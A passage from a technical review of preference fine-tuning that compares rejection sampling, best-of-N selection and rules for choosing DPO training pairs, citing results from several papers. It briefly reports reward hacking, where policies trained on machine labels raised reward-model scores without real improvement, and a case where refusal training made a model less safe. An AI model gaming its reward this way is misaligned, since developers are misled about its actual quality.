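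The comparison with "direct" also changes the amount of data. The TL;DR set has 93,000 human comparisons, whereas four pairs for each of the 117,000 SFT prompts come to about 468,000. The comparison between the two sampled sources is better controlled, since both use the same prompts and the same labeller. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two hinge losses, which stop widening the margin between two responses once it is large enough. Rejection sampling ("rso-sample-rank") beat "sft-sample-rank" on both tasks with all three losses, by 1.4 to 2.8 AutoSxS points.

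Two baselines, RAFT and ReST, fine-tuned the model on its own high-scoring responses without comparisons. RAFT, which trains on the best candidate, reached 53.77% on TL;DR and 24.99% on HH. ReST, which trains on every candidate above a reward threshold, reached 34.36% and 15.58%. Both scored far below RSO, so the rejected responses appear to be useful as well as the chosen ones.

A reward model also makes it possible to create pairs for a task with no human comparisons. Liu and colleagues used the models and comparisons from TL;DR to generate pairs for news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset. With the DPO loss, AutoSxS was 37.36% for "direct", 38.63% for "sft-sample-rank" and 39.71% for "rso-sample-rank". The order was the same as before, but the differences were small.

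### How strict the selection should be

On TL;DR, Liu and colleagues tried β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for the acceptance rule, and 0.5 gave the highest win rate as measured by the proxy, the same model that selected the responses. Keeping the 8 top-scoring responses out of 64 (β = 0) was therefore not the best choice even for raising the proxy's score. One possible reason is that those 8 have similar rewards, so the ranking model has to label close pairs, where its mistakes are probably most common.

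Another experiment asked whether it is necessary to discard any candidates. With 64 responses, one can train on 32 random pairs, or hold a tournament in which the winner of each pair goes on to meet another winner. A tournament among 64 responses gives 63 pairs, and the later ones compare good responses with each other. The results on TL;DR were:

| Responses | Pairing | Pairs per prompt | Proxy | AutoSxS |
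|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 from the SFT model | random | 4 | 88.63% | 68.51% |
| 8 from the SFT model | tournament | 7 | 90.69% | 68.57% |
| 64 from the SFT model | random | 32 | 88.91% | 68.84% |
| 64 from the SFT model | tournament | 63 | 91.14% | 71.08% |
| 8 selected by RSO | random | 4 | 92.37% | 71.86% |
| 8 selected by RSO | tournament | 7 | 93.35% | 71.69% |

Increasing the number of random pairs per prompt from 4 to 32 raised AutoSxS by only 0.3 points. Including more comparisons between good responses helped more, and both RSO and the large tournament do this. The tournament among all 64 responses came within 0.8 points of RSO. This gap may be noise, because the paper gives AutoSxS figures of both 69.02% and 68.51% for what appears to be the same model, trained on 4 random pairs of SFT responses. RSO's clearer advantage is that it needs only 4 training pairs per prompt, compared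 with 63 for the tournament.

The benefit of rejection sampling changed with the size of the policy. With an 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL policy, AutoSxS on TL;DR was 85.03% for "direct", 85.66% for "sft-sample-rank" and 86.01% for "rso-sample-rank", so rejection sampling added only 0.4 points. On HH, the figures were 52.80%, 66.79% and 70.26%, so rejection sampling added 3.5 points, more than twice its effect with the small model. Most of the gain on HH still came from sampling and labelling.

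### Human ratings

Liu and colleagues also recruited 47 raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each rater saw three responses side by side, one from each kind of model, gave each a score from 1 to 5, and chose the best. Three raters judged every example, and the majority decided the choice. With the DPO loss, the results were:

| Source of pairs | TL;DR: chosen as best | TL;DR: score | HH: chosen as best | HH: score |
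|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct | 21% | 3.84 | 15% | 3.04 |
| sft-sample-rank | 10% | 3.74 | 22% | 3.21 |
| rso-sample-rank | 48% | 4.02 | 31% | 3.37 |

The raters chose RSO more than twice as often as ordinary DPO on both tasks. But on TL;DR they liked "sft-sample-rank" less than "direct", although it scored higher on the proxy, the gold model and AutoSxS. The same happened with a hinge loss, where they chose "sft-sample-rank" 11% of the time and "direct" 21%. It seems that replacing human comparisons with machine-labelled ones made the summaries worse for people, and that rejection sampling more than made up for the loss. These ratings are the paper's best evidence for rejection sampling, and they also show that a gain of one or two points on the automatic measures may not be a gain for readers.

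### An outside comparison

A later paper, *BRAIn* (2024), found no advantage for RSO on the same two tasks. It used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model for HH and a public summarisation model for TL;DR, with Mixtral 8x7B as an independent judge. On HH, the win rates against the reference answers were 67.0% for DPO on human pairs, 66.7% for DPO on labelled SFT samples and 67.2% for RSO, each ±1.3 points. On TL;DR, the corresponding rates were 60.3%, 60.6% and 60.4%.

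The reward model used in training gave very different win rates on HH from the judge's, at 54.6%, 87.4% and 84.6%. The policies trained on machine labels had therefore learned to score higher on the reward model without improving by the judge's assessment, which *BRAIn* attributes to reward hacking.

This is weaker evidence against rejection sampling than it appears. *BRAIn* describes 32 samples per prompt, arranged in 16 pairs, for both RSO and plain sampling, so it is unclear how many candidates RSO discarded. If RSO generated 32 and kept them all, the two methods would be the same. The comparison with human pairs does not have this problem, and its result conflicts with the large gain Liu and colleagues found on HH. The two papers use different policies, reward models and judges, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflict.

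*BRAIn* also tested a way to use rewards without discarding any responses. It weights each response in proportion to exp(r), scaled so that the weights for a prompt add up to one. RSO turns the same exponential weights into acceptance probabilities. Using these weights within each of the 16 pairs, in place of a hard label, raised the HH win rate from 66.8% to 69.3%. Comparing all 32 responses at once raised it to 73.9%. The second change departs from pairwise DPO, but the gain suggests that reducing scores to a few yes-or-no labels wastes information.

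### Low acceptance rates

Xiong and colleagues object that rejection sampling accepts too few candidates when β is small. If the candidates score one point below the best possible response and β is 0.1, each has an acceptance probability of exp(−10), or about 0.000045, so it would take about 22,000 candidates to get one accepted response. With a pool of 64 candidates, RSO would still return 8 responses because it keeps lowering r_max until it has enough, but they would be little more than the 8 highest-scoring candidates.

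That figure applies when every candidate is equally far from the best. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average candidate is still one point below the top, but the overall acceptance rate is about 5%, because the few candidates near the top are likely to pass. The rate also rises quickly with β. At the β of 0.5 that Liu and colleagues used, even a pool in which every candidate is one point below the top would have a rate of 14%, or about 9 out of 64. The objection therefore applies to sampling from DPO's target policy with a typical β of 0.1 or less, and much less to RSO with its developers' settings.

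The remedy that Xiong and colleagues propose is to approach the target through intermediate distributions. Multi-step RSO replaces the single jump from π_ref to π_ref · exp(r/β) with a path on which β starts large and decreases:

π_ref → π_ref · exp(r/β₁) → π_ref · exp(r/β₂) → … → π_ref · exp(r/β)

Each step draws its candidates from the previous distribution. A step from β₁ to β₂ accepts a candidate with probability exp((r − r_max)(1/β₂ − 1/β₁)), which is much higher than the probability for the whole jump. In the example with a gap of one point and β = 0.1, eleven equal steps in 1/β each accept exp(−10/11), or about 40%, of the candidates. Choosing the number of steps this way always keeps the rate per step above exp(−1), or about 37%.

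Training a model at each step and using it to generate fresh candidates for the next reduces the number of candidates needed. Each step needs about 2.5 candidates for every response it accepts, which adds up to 27 across the eleven steps, instead of 22,000. Filtering one pool eleven times would not reduce the number, because the eleven rates multiply to the same 0.000045. However, the developer has to train a model eleven times, and each model only approximates its target distribution.

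### Testing multi-step RSO

Xiong and colleagues tested both versions of RSO with Open-LLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on the helpfulness part of Anthropic HH. The gold model, UltraRM-13B, labelled 77,000 comparisons. Offline DPO trained on these comparisons directly, while RSO and multi-step RSO first used them to train a separate reward model, which then labelled newly generated responses. All the methods used a final β of 0.1 in the DPO loss.

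A fifth method, called hybrid, is not offline. It started with 25,000 of the comparisons and obtained 52,000 new gold labels in later rounds, on responses from the current model and the initial one. It therefore used the same total number of gold labels as offline DPO.

The first three results columns cover held-out HH prompts, and the last three cover 5,000 prompts from a different dataset, UltraFeedback. Win rates and GPT-4 scores are relative to offline DPO, with ties counted as half.

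| Method | HH: gold reward | HH: gold win rate | HH: GPT-4 score | UltraFeedback: gold reward | UltraFeedback: gold win rate | UltraFeedback: GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.27 | – | – | −0.21 | – | – |
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 50% | 50% | 1.71 | 50% | 50% |
| RSO | 2.25 | 54% | 53% | 1.89 | 55% | 52% |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 63% | 57% | 2.41 | 64% | 60% |
| Hybrid, new labels in rounds | 2.67 | 67% | 65% | 2.46 | 66% | 59% |

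Single-step RSO was only slightly better than DPO. When GPT-4 compared their answers to 100 HH prompts, RSO won 36, DPO won 30 and 34 were ties, a difference that could easily be chance. RSO's answers were also longer, averaging 275 in length against DPO's 241, which may have raised its scores. Its advantage in gold reward shrank at a lower sampling temperature. However, Xiong and colleagues used the gold model to pick the best DPO checkpoint, which made DPO harder to beat.

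The multi-step version did clearly better, especially on unfamiliar prompts. Its gold reward fell by 0.18 between HH and UltraFeedback, compared with 0.44 for DPO, and GPT-4 preferred its answers on 35 UltraFeedback prompts and DPO's on 14. Length does not explain this result, since its answers averaged 240. Multi-step RSO also came close to the hybrid method without any new gold labels. However, the hybrid method's 59% on UltraFeedback is doubtful, because the paper's counts of wins, losses and ties for that test give 52%.

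More accurate sampling is unlikely to have caused the improvement. Xiong and colleagues trained in three steps of 25,000 prompts each, lowering β in the loss from 0.5 to 0.3 to 0.1. In every step they kept 2 of 8 candidates and set β in the acceptance rule to 3, which they chose from 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 for its performance. With β = 3, a candidate one point below the best still has a 72% chance of acceptance, so the selection was close to random and far from the distributions in the theory. Single-step RSO used the stricter value of 0.5. The obvious remaining explanation is that multi-step RSO trained in three rounds, with fresh responses from a better model each time.

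### Selecting by rank

Most developers avoid the acceptance problem by keeping the highest-scoring candidates. Lambert calls this version of rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning. WebGPT and Llama 2 used it as a baseline or a training stage.

*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) shows that the simpler method of keeping the top K of N candidates also produces the optimal policy for a KL-regularised objective, but with a reshaped reward. For K = 1, a candidate that scores higher than a fraction F of the reference policy's responses is the best of N with probability F^(N−1). In a pool of 64, a response at the 90th percentile has a 0.1% chance of being kept, and one at the 99th percentile has a 53% chance.

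RSO reweights the reference policy by the size of the reward, while best-of-N reweights it by the reward's rank. If the reward model doubled all its scores, RSO would become stricter, exactly as if β had been halved, but best-of-N would keep the same response. Selection by rank is therefore safer when the scale of the rewards is arbitrary or varies between prompts, as it may when each prompt has its own random baseline. RSO is more sensible when the size of the gap between rewards is meaningful. If all 64 candidates are almost equally good, RSO chooses among them nearly at random, but best-of-N still picks the one with the top score.

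### Later uses of the rule

More recently, *Ada-RS* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the exponential rule to whole pairs. It trained Qwen3-8B to call shopping tools correctly without reasoning at length on easy requests. For each request, a teacher model generated three responses with reasoning and three without. The reward was 1 for a correct call and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for each sentence of reasoning. The penalty was larger when more of the six responses were correct.

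The method keeps a pair of responses with probability exp((Δ − Δ_max)/β), where Δ is the reward gap between the two responses and Δ_max is the largest gap for that request. This selection no longer approximates sampling from π*. It tends to select pairs with one good response and one bad one, whereas RSO tends to select pairs in which both responses are good.

They measured how β affected the share of pairs accepted and the trained model's performance on 2,510 tool calls:

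| β | Pairs accepted | Correct calls | Calls with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 84.1% | 50.6% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 86.3% | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 89.2% | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 23% | 89.7% | 17.0% |
| almost 0 | 10% | 90.0% | 13.0% |

Strict selection worked at least as well as any other setting here and took a tenth of the training time that all 120,000 pairs would have needed. The differences in accuracy among the last three rows are small enough to be noise. The result fits Liu and colleagues' advice to use a small β when the reward is reliable, because a tool call, unlike a summary, can be checked by a program.

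Besides selecting responses, Ge and colleagues added a second loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen ones. Without this term, at β = 0.1, accuracy fell from 89.2% to 63.8% and the model reasoned before every call.

*CRPO* (2025) uses RSO as a baseline in machine translation and reports slightly higher translation scores for it than for RS-DPO, which keeps only pairs with a large reward gap. On one measure, RSO scored 0.8197, while two versions of RS-DPO scored 0.8134 and 0.8140. *CRPO*'s own method did better than both RSO and RS-DPO on almost all translation directions. It chooses pairs using both the reward and the probability that the reference policy gives each translation. That probability cancels out of RSO's acceptance rule.

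## Which candidates should be paired?

A pool of 16 scored candidates contains 120 possible pairs, and a pool of 64 contains 2,016. Researchers usually keep one pair per prompt, with the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. This works well with about five candidates but can make the trained model worse with larger pools. Researchers disagree about whether the quality of the chosen response matters more than its distance from the rejected one.

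### What best-of-N selects

Let F be the share of the reference policy's responses that a candidate outscores. If no two responses tie, F is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for an ordinary sample, while the best of N samples has density N·F^(N−1). The KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference policy is the average logarithm of that density over the selected responses. Among them, ln F averages −1/N, so:

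KL = ln N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Ties and repeated responses make the true divergence smaller, so for a language model the formula is an upper bound. This bound depends only on N, not on the prompt or the reward model. The table gives the bound in nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and the expected reward of the best candidate if rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

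| N | KL bound | Expected best reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | μ + 0.56σ |
| 5 | 0.81 | μ + 1.16σ |
| 8 | 1.20 | μ + 1.42σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | μ + 1.77σ |
| 64 | 3.17 | μ + 2.34σ |
| 200 | 4.30 | μ + 2.75σ |

If rewards are normally distributed, going from 8 candidates to 64 raises the expected reward of the best one by 0.92σ and takes eight times as much generation. Going from 64 to 200 adds another 0.4σ. Best-of-N is still efficient for the amount it diverges from the reference policy. Best-of-8 gains 1.42σ on average with a divergence of 1.20 nats, and no policy with that divergence can gain more than 1.55σ.

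The bound applies to the chosen responses in the dataset. A model trained on them with DPO may end up much further from the reference policy, depending on β, the rejected responses and how long it is trained.

### Choosing the rejected response

*RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares three rules for pairing the same sets of responses. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters generated 16 responses per prompt, and a reward model with 6.9 billion parameters scored them. Two of the rules keep one pair per prompt. One pairs the best response with the worst, and the other pairs the best with a random other response. The third, the paper's own, keeps every pair for which σ((r₁ − r₂)/τ) exceeds a threshold η, where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards, σ is the logistic function and τ scales the reward gap. With τ = 1, thresholds of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 require reward gaps of more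 than about 2.20, 1.73 and 1.39.

The table shows the results for 10,300 prompts from Anthropic HH. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers to 80 two-turn questions on a 10-point scale. The AlpacaEval figures come from an older version of the benchmark, with 300 questions and a weaker baseline. Their standard errors are 2.3 to 2.8 points.

| Rule | Pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 5.12 | 60.2% |
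| Existing human pairs | 10,300 | 5.26 | 65.3% |
| Best and random | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0% |
| Best and worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5% |
| Gap above 2.20 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8% |
| Gap above 1.73 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
| Gap above 1.39 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7% |

Even the loosest threshold kept only about 6 of the 120 pairs per prompt. RS-DPO scored highest, and Khaki and colleagues report that it still did on MT-Bench when they cut its data to an average of one pair per prompt. But the differences are small compared with the noise. A separate test with η set to 0.85 and τ to 0.8 also required a gap of 1.39, so it repeated the last row almost exactly, yet it scored 77.3%, which is 2.3 points lower. On prompts from WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, loosening the threshold from 1.73 to 1.39 reduced the AlpacaEval score from 74.9% to 67.6%, so the best threshold for one dataset may be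 poor for another.

The effect of a fixed threshold also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. A second reward model, trained on less data, gave scores that were closer together. At the threshold of 1.73, it yielded 11,458 pairs from the WebGPT prompts, compared with 33,755 for the first model.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested much larger pools. The researchers generated up to 400 responses per prompt with Llama 3 and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then trained the models on the best and worst. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 45.2% with 5 candidates to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

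To find out why, they picked out seven responses from each pool: the best, the worst, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They then trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings. With the best of 400 responses as chosen, the scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct were:

| Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|
| Worst | 42.0% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% |
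| μ − σ | 48.3% |
| μ | 48.2% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% |

In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, rejected responses anywhere from μ − 2σ up to the average worked about equally well, so the results don't fully support their conclusion that μ − 2σ is the crucial position. Results were worse when the rejected response was the very worst one or nearly as good as the chosen one. In a normal distribution, only about 9 of 400 responses fall below μ − 2σ, yet avoiding them raised the score by 7 points.

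They attribute this to overfitting, because training on the best and worst responses gave the lowest training loss of the pairings they tracked but not the best model. In support, they argue that the loss saturates when the reward gap is large. This doesn't quite follow, because the reward model's scores do not appear in the DPO loss. A more likely reason is that the worst of several hundred responses has an obvious defect. The model quickly learns to avoid it, the pair's weight in the gradient shrinks, and the model learns little about the difference between a good response and an ordinary one. In a large pool, the top-ranked response is also more likely to owe its place to a scoring error.

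As a practical rule, Xiao and colleagues propose rejecting the worst of 5 random candidates and choosing the best of all N. They describe the worst of 5 as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, although its expected reward is only μ − 1.16σ. The discrepancy hardly matters, because results are about the same across that range. Under this rule, scores rose for all four models as N went from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct between 100 and 200.

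The gain is modest for 80 times as many candidates. With 400 candidates and a rejected response at μ − 2σ, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 49.1%, compared with 45.2% using the best and worst of 5. Xiao and colleagues also quote a score of 48.2% from *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) for the same model trained with DPO on the best and worst of 5.

### Is the chosen response what matters?

Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen response largely determines the result. They started with Tülu 3 8B SFT and collected five responses to each prompt from various models. A 27-billion-parameter reward model ranked these as best, high, medium, low and worst. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores after DPO for two prompt sets. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7%.

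| Chosen | Rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

On UltraFeedback, changing the chosen response moved the score by 10.7 points, and changing the rejected one moved it by 2.9. But a better chosen response also widens the gap between the two when the rejected one stays the same, so Pan and colleagues built datasets with nearly equal gaps. Better chosen responses still added 7.1 to 8.7 points. With the same chosen responses and different rejected ones, widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8.

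Their theoretical argument starts from a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. If π_w is the distribution of chosen responses and π_l that of rejected ones, then:

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β) · π_ref(y|x)

The formula assumes that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently. Response a then beats response b in the data with frequency proportional to π_w(a)·π_l(b), and b beats a with frequency proportional to π_w(b)·π_l(a). The loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap between a and b equals the logarithm of the ratio of these frequencies, which is log[π_w(a)/π_l(a)] − log[π_w(b)/π_l(b)]. An implicit reward of log(π_w/π_l) for each response satisfies this for every pair, which gives the formula.

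Pairs from a single scored pool break the assumption, because the chosen response always outscores the rejected one. Suppose a scorer ranks four responses A, B, C and D, and the dataset contains each of the six pairs once. B is chosen twice and rejected once, while C is chosen once and rejected twice, so the formula puts the implicit reward gap between them at ln 4, or 1.39. But B is always chosen over C, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and there is no finite optimum. The formula therefore describes best-and-worst pairing poorly. It fits much better when one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones.

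### Learning from pairs of weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built that kind of dataset in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They hypothesise that a model can improve by learning the difference between two responses even when neither is better than what it already writes. They too trained Tülu 3 8B SFT. A small model wrote every chosen response and a smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected response, with no judge. The averages below cover 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following.

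| Training pairs | Average of the chosen responses' writer | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

The original Tülu 3 pairs used responses from models as large as 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgements, but the simpler data performed as well. Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs. Its labels matched the size-based labels 80.5% of the time, and training on the GPT-4o labels gave a score of 62.9.

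The "weak" models that write the chosen responses are weaker only on average. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark and the model it helped to train scored 31.2, so some of the improvement may come from chosen responses that were better. Grade-school maths with the Llama pairs gives clearer evidence, because the model that wrote the chosen responses scored 75.7, slightly below the trained model's starting score of 76.0, and the trained model still rose to 81.5. In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model, and its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 63.2, and fine-tuning on its own answers alone lowered it to 62.7.

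Pan and colleagues' formula predicts delta learning, although they infer from it that the chosen responses limit DPO's performance. Suppose the model in training answers a question correctly 70% of the time, the writer of the chosen responses 60% and the writer of the rejected responses 40%, and that responses differ only in correctness. The ratio π_w/π_l is 1.5 for a correct answer and 0.67 for a wrong one. With β = 1, this multiplies the model's odds of a correct answer by 2.25, and its accuracy rises from 70% to 84%, well above that of either writer. A smaller β would raise the model's accuracy further.

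If the rejected responses come from the model itself, the formula with β = 1 reduces to π_w, and accuracy falls to 60%. The quality of the chosen responses then does limit how good the trained model can be. Pan and colleagues tested a similar case by keeping the chosen responses fixed and drawing new rejected ones from the model as it trained. On UltraFeedback the result was 37.6%, close to the 35.8% from ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

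Geng and colleagues also analyse a simpler setting, logistic regression, where a model's skill is the cosine of the angle between its weights and the true ones. If the student has skill α₀ and the two teachers have skills α_c and α_r, the useful part of the update is proportional to (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²). It therefore depends on the gap between the teachers' skills rather than on how skilled either teacher is. Any overlap between the teachers' errors and the student's own works against this improvement, but the overlap is usually small when there are many dimensions. If training continues for too long, the student also learns the teachers' errors.

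A model extrapolates every consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses, including irrelevant ones. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer before Geng and colleagues trained it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. After training, it produced 81 per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading.

The same effect can make a dataset of ordinary responses harmful to train on. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) paired responses from Gemma 2 9B with responses from Mistral 7B, always marking the stronger Gemma model's response as chosen. Training Llama 3.2 1B on these pairs lowered its length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 14.2% to 10.3%. When a reward model labelled the same pairs instead, the score rose to 20.0%. Gemma and Mistral differed in style, for example in their use of emojis, and the trained model picked up those differences.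 Pairing models from one family, as Geng and colleagues did, probably removes many of these differences.

Studies still disagree on whether gains continue once the chosen responses are better than the trained model's own. Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and found that gains levelled off once the chosen responses were about as good as the trained model's own. Pan and colleagues used the same starting model and found that gains continued up to the best responses. The choice of benchmark may partly explain the difference. On UltraFeedback, moving from low-quality to the best chosen responses added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 1.1 on grade-school maths and 0.9 on instruction following, and Geng and colleagues average over many tests like the last two.

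The two sets of results are therefore mostly compatible. Chosen responses much worse than the model's own reduce the benefit, and very good ones help most with the qualities that chat judges reward. A developer who samples from the model being trained and keeps the best of several candidates already has chosen responses that are better than the model's usual output. The developer still has to choose which response to reject, and the evidence favours a clear quality gap between the two responses over an extreme one. Geng and colleagues found that gains grew with the average gap up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then stopped growing.

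### Pairs that are too similar

Two of the 21 Qwen datasets made the model trained on them worse. In these two, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. During training, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does more damage when both responses are much better than anything the model being trained would write, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

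*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) traces likelihood displacement, its term for a fall in the probability of the chosen response, to pairs of similar responses. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's raw scores are 3 for the chosen response, 3 for the rejected one and 0 for a third, which gives probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The first two share almost all their features, so training separates them mainly by adjusting the one feature on which they differ. If the third response has a lot of that feature, the adjustment might change the scores to 3, 2 and 4. The chosen response now scores one point higher than the rejected one, which lowers the loss, but the probabilities are 24%, 9% and 67%.

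Displacement can move probability from the preferred response to a third response that is the opposite of what the developer wanted. This happened when Razin and colleagues trained a language model to refuse unsafe prompts, and the model became less safe. They propose the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which compares the model's internal representations of the two responses in a pair. Removing the pairs with the highest length-adjusted scores prevented the problem.

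A threshold on the reward gap does not reliably remove pairs with nearly identical wording, because the two responses can still have very different rewards. It can also remove pairs whose responses have similar rewards but nothing else in common. Small reward gaps did not cause a collapse in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. With 200 candidates, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 34.6% after training on pairs at μ + 2σ and μ + σ, compared with 48.2% for pairs at μ + 2σ and μ − 2σ, and 23.8% before training.

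### Scoring the pair as a whole

Huang and Goyal's measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), favours pairs that differ a lot in reward and little in everything else:

DCRM = (σ(reward gap) − 0.5) / (edit distance + log-probability difference + 1)

The edit distance is the number of tokens that must change to turn one response into the other. The log-probability difference is how much more likely the reference policy is to write one response than the other. Across many training sets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone and −0.51 and −0.55 for the two distances.

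DCRM was tested as a selection rule by generating five responses per prompt and keeping the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the best and worst responses. With responses from the model being trained, this raised Llama 3.2 1B from 22.8% to 24.8% on length-controlled AlpacaEval but left Llama 2 7B Chat almost unchanged at 22.4%. With responses from Mistral 7B, both models gained about 2 points. The largest gain, from 20.0% to 24.5%, came with pairs from two different sources, but that baseline had only one response from each source.

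It is unclear how much each part of the formula contributes. For Llama 2, leaving out the edit distance raised the AlpacaEval score to 24.0% but lowered the scores on two other benchmarks. Leaving out the reward gap, so that the rule picked the most similar pair, lowered the AlpacaEval score to 14.8%. This fits the work on displacement. Similar responses make a useful pair only if one is clearly better.

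Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, derive a selection rule from the effect of one DPO step on the expected score of the model's responses. Their method, GAP-DPO, chooses the pair that maximises:

σ(−z) · (q₁ − q₂)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the scores of the two responses, and z is the implicit reward gap according to an earlier or auxiliary model. The first factor gives more weight to pairs that this model ranks wrongly. If that model is the reference policy itself, z is zero for every pair and the rule pairs the best response with the worst. The derivation assumes that the gradients for the two responses are nearly unrelated and about equal in size. This assumption is least plausible when the responses are almost identical.

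They tested it with Llama 2 7B on writing in the style of particular users, with 10 candidates per prompt. The score was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with what the user actually wrote. The table gives ROUGE-1, which counts single words. The second column shows the highest score among the five methods they compared it against.

| Task | Best earlier method | Best and worst by ROUGE | GAP-DPO |
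|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.417 | 0.448 | 0.448 |
| Product reviews | 0.464 | 0.496 | 0.499 |
| News headlines | 0.227 | 0.251 | 0.264 |
| Book reviews | 0.341 | 0.383 | 0.386 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from ranking candidates by ROUGE, and the extra factor matters only for headlines. ROUGE was also the evaluation metric, so the advantage over methods that selected pairs without it is not surprising.

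Good chosen responses are not enough on their own, as one of the weaker baselines shows. It used the user's real text as the chosen response and a random sample from the base model as the rejected one. The real text has the highest possible ROUGE score, yet training on these pairs lowered the fine-tuned model's score on abstracts from 0.367 to 0.249.

### How many candidates to generate

All of these rules use a fixed number of candidates, although some prompts need fewer than others. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varies the number. It generates three responses, estimates the mean and spread of their rewards, and keeps sampling as long as the expected improvement in the best reward is larger than a set penalty per sample. It therefore stops early when the responses all score about the same, or when one already scores far above the rest.

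The adaptive method saves many samples when the goal is to answer questions. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.0% accuracy with an average of 6.5 samples, compared with 55.2% when choosing the best of 32. The evidence for DPO is weaker. Wan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for seven rounds on pairs from the MATH training problems, using either 16 candidates per prompt or between 3 and 16. Accuracy was comparable, and the adaptive method needed fewer samples as training went on. However, it ranked responses with a reward adjusted for whether the final answer was correct, while the fixed-size method used the unadjusted reward, so better labels may have made up for smaller pools.

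The stopping rule is also based only on the best response, but a DPO pair needs a suitable rejected response too. When a prompt's first few responses score almost the same, the rule stops sampling and leaves a pair with a small score gap. Such pairs improved Xiao and colleagues' models least. Dropping these prompts, as RS-DPO does when no pair passes its threshold, would avoid training on such pairs.

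## Should the model being trained write the responses itself?

The model being trained should usually write the responses itself if its answers are already about as good as those from the other available sources. A weaker model may learn more by training first on other models' responses and then on its own. Most of the evidence comes from chat benchmarks and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

Candidate responses can also come from a stronger model, a pool of many models, or people. UltraFeedback, the dataset used in many of these experiments, draws on a pool of 17 models. It contains four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, with scores from GPT-4. There is little direct evidence about responses written by people. In Jin and colleagues' test, marking users' real writing as better than the model's samples made the model worse, but the task was to imitate a personal style.

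### What each source can teach

A preference pair affects a model most directly when it contains text the model is likely to write. If a model makes a particular error in 30% of its answers, two samples have a 42% chance of including exactly one answer with the error, and training on that pair makes the error less likely. An outside model might never make this error. If its rejected response has a probability of one in a billion under the model being trained, lowering that probability frees almost no probability for better answers. The pair can then help only through its chosen response and through the effect of shared parameters on other responses.

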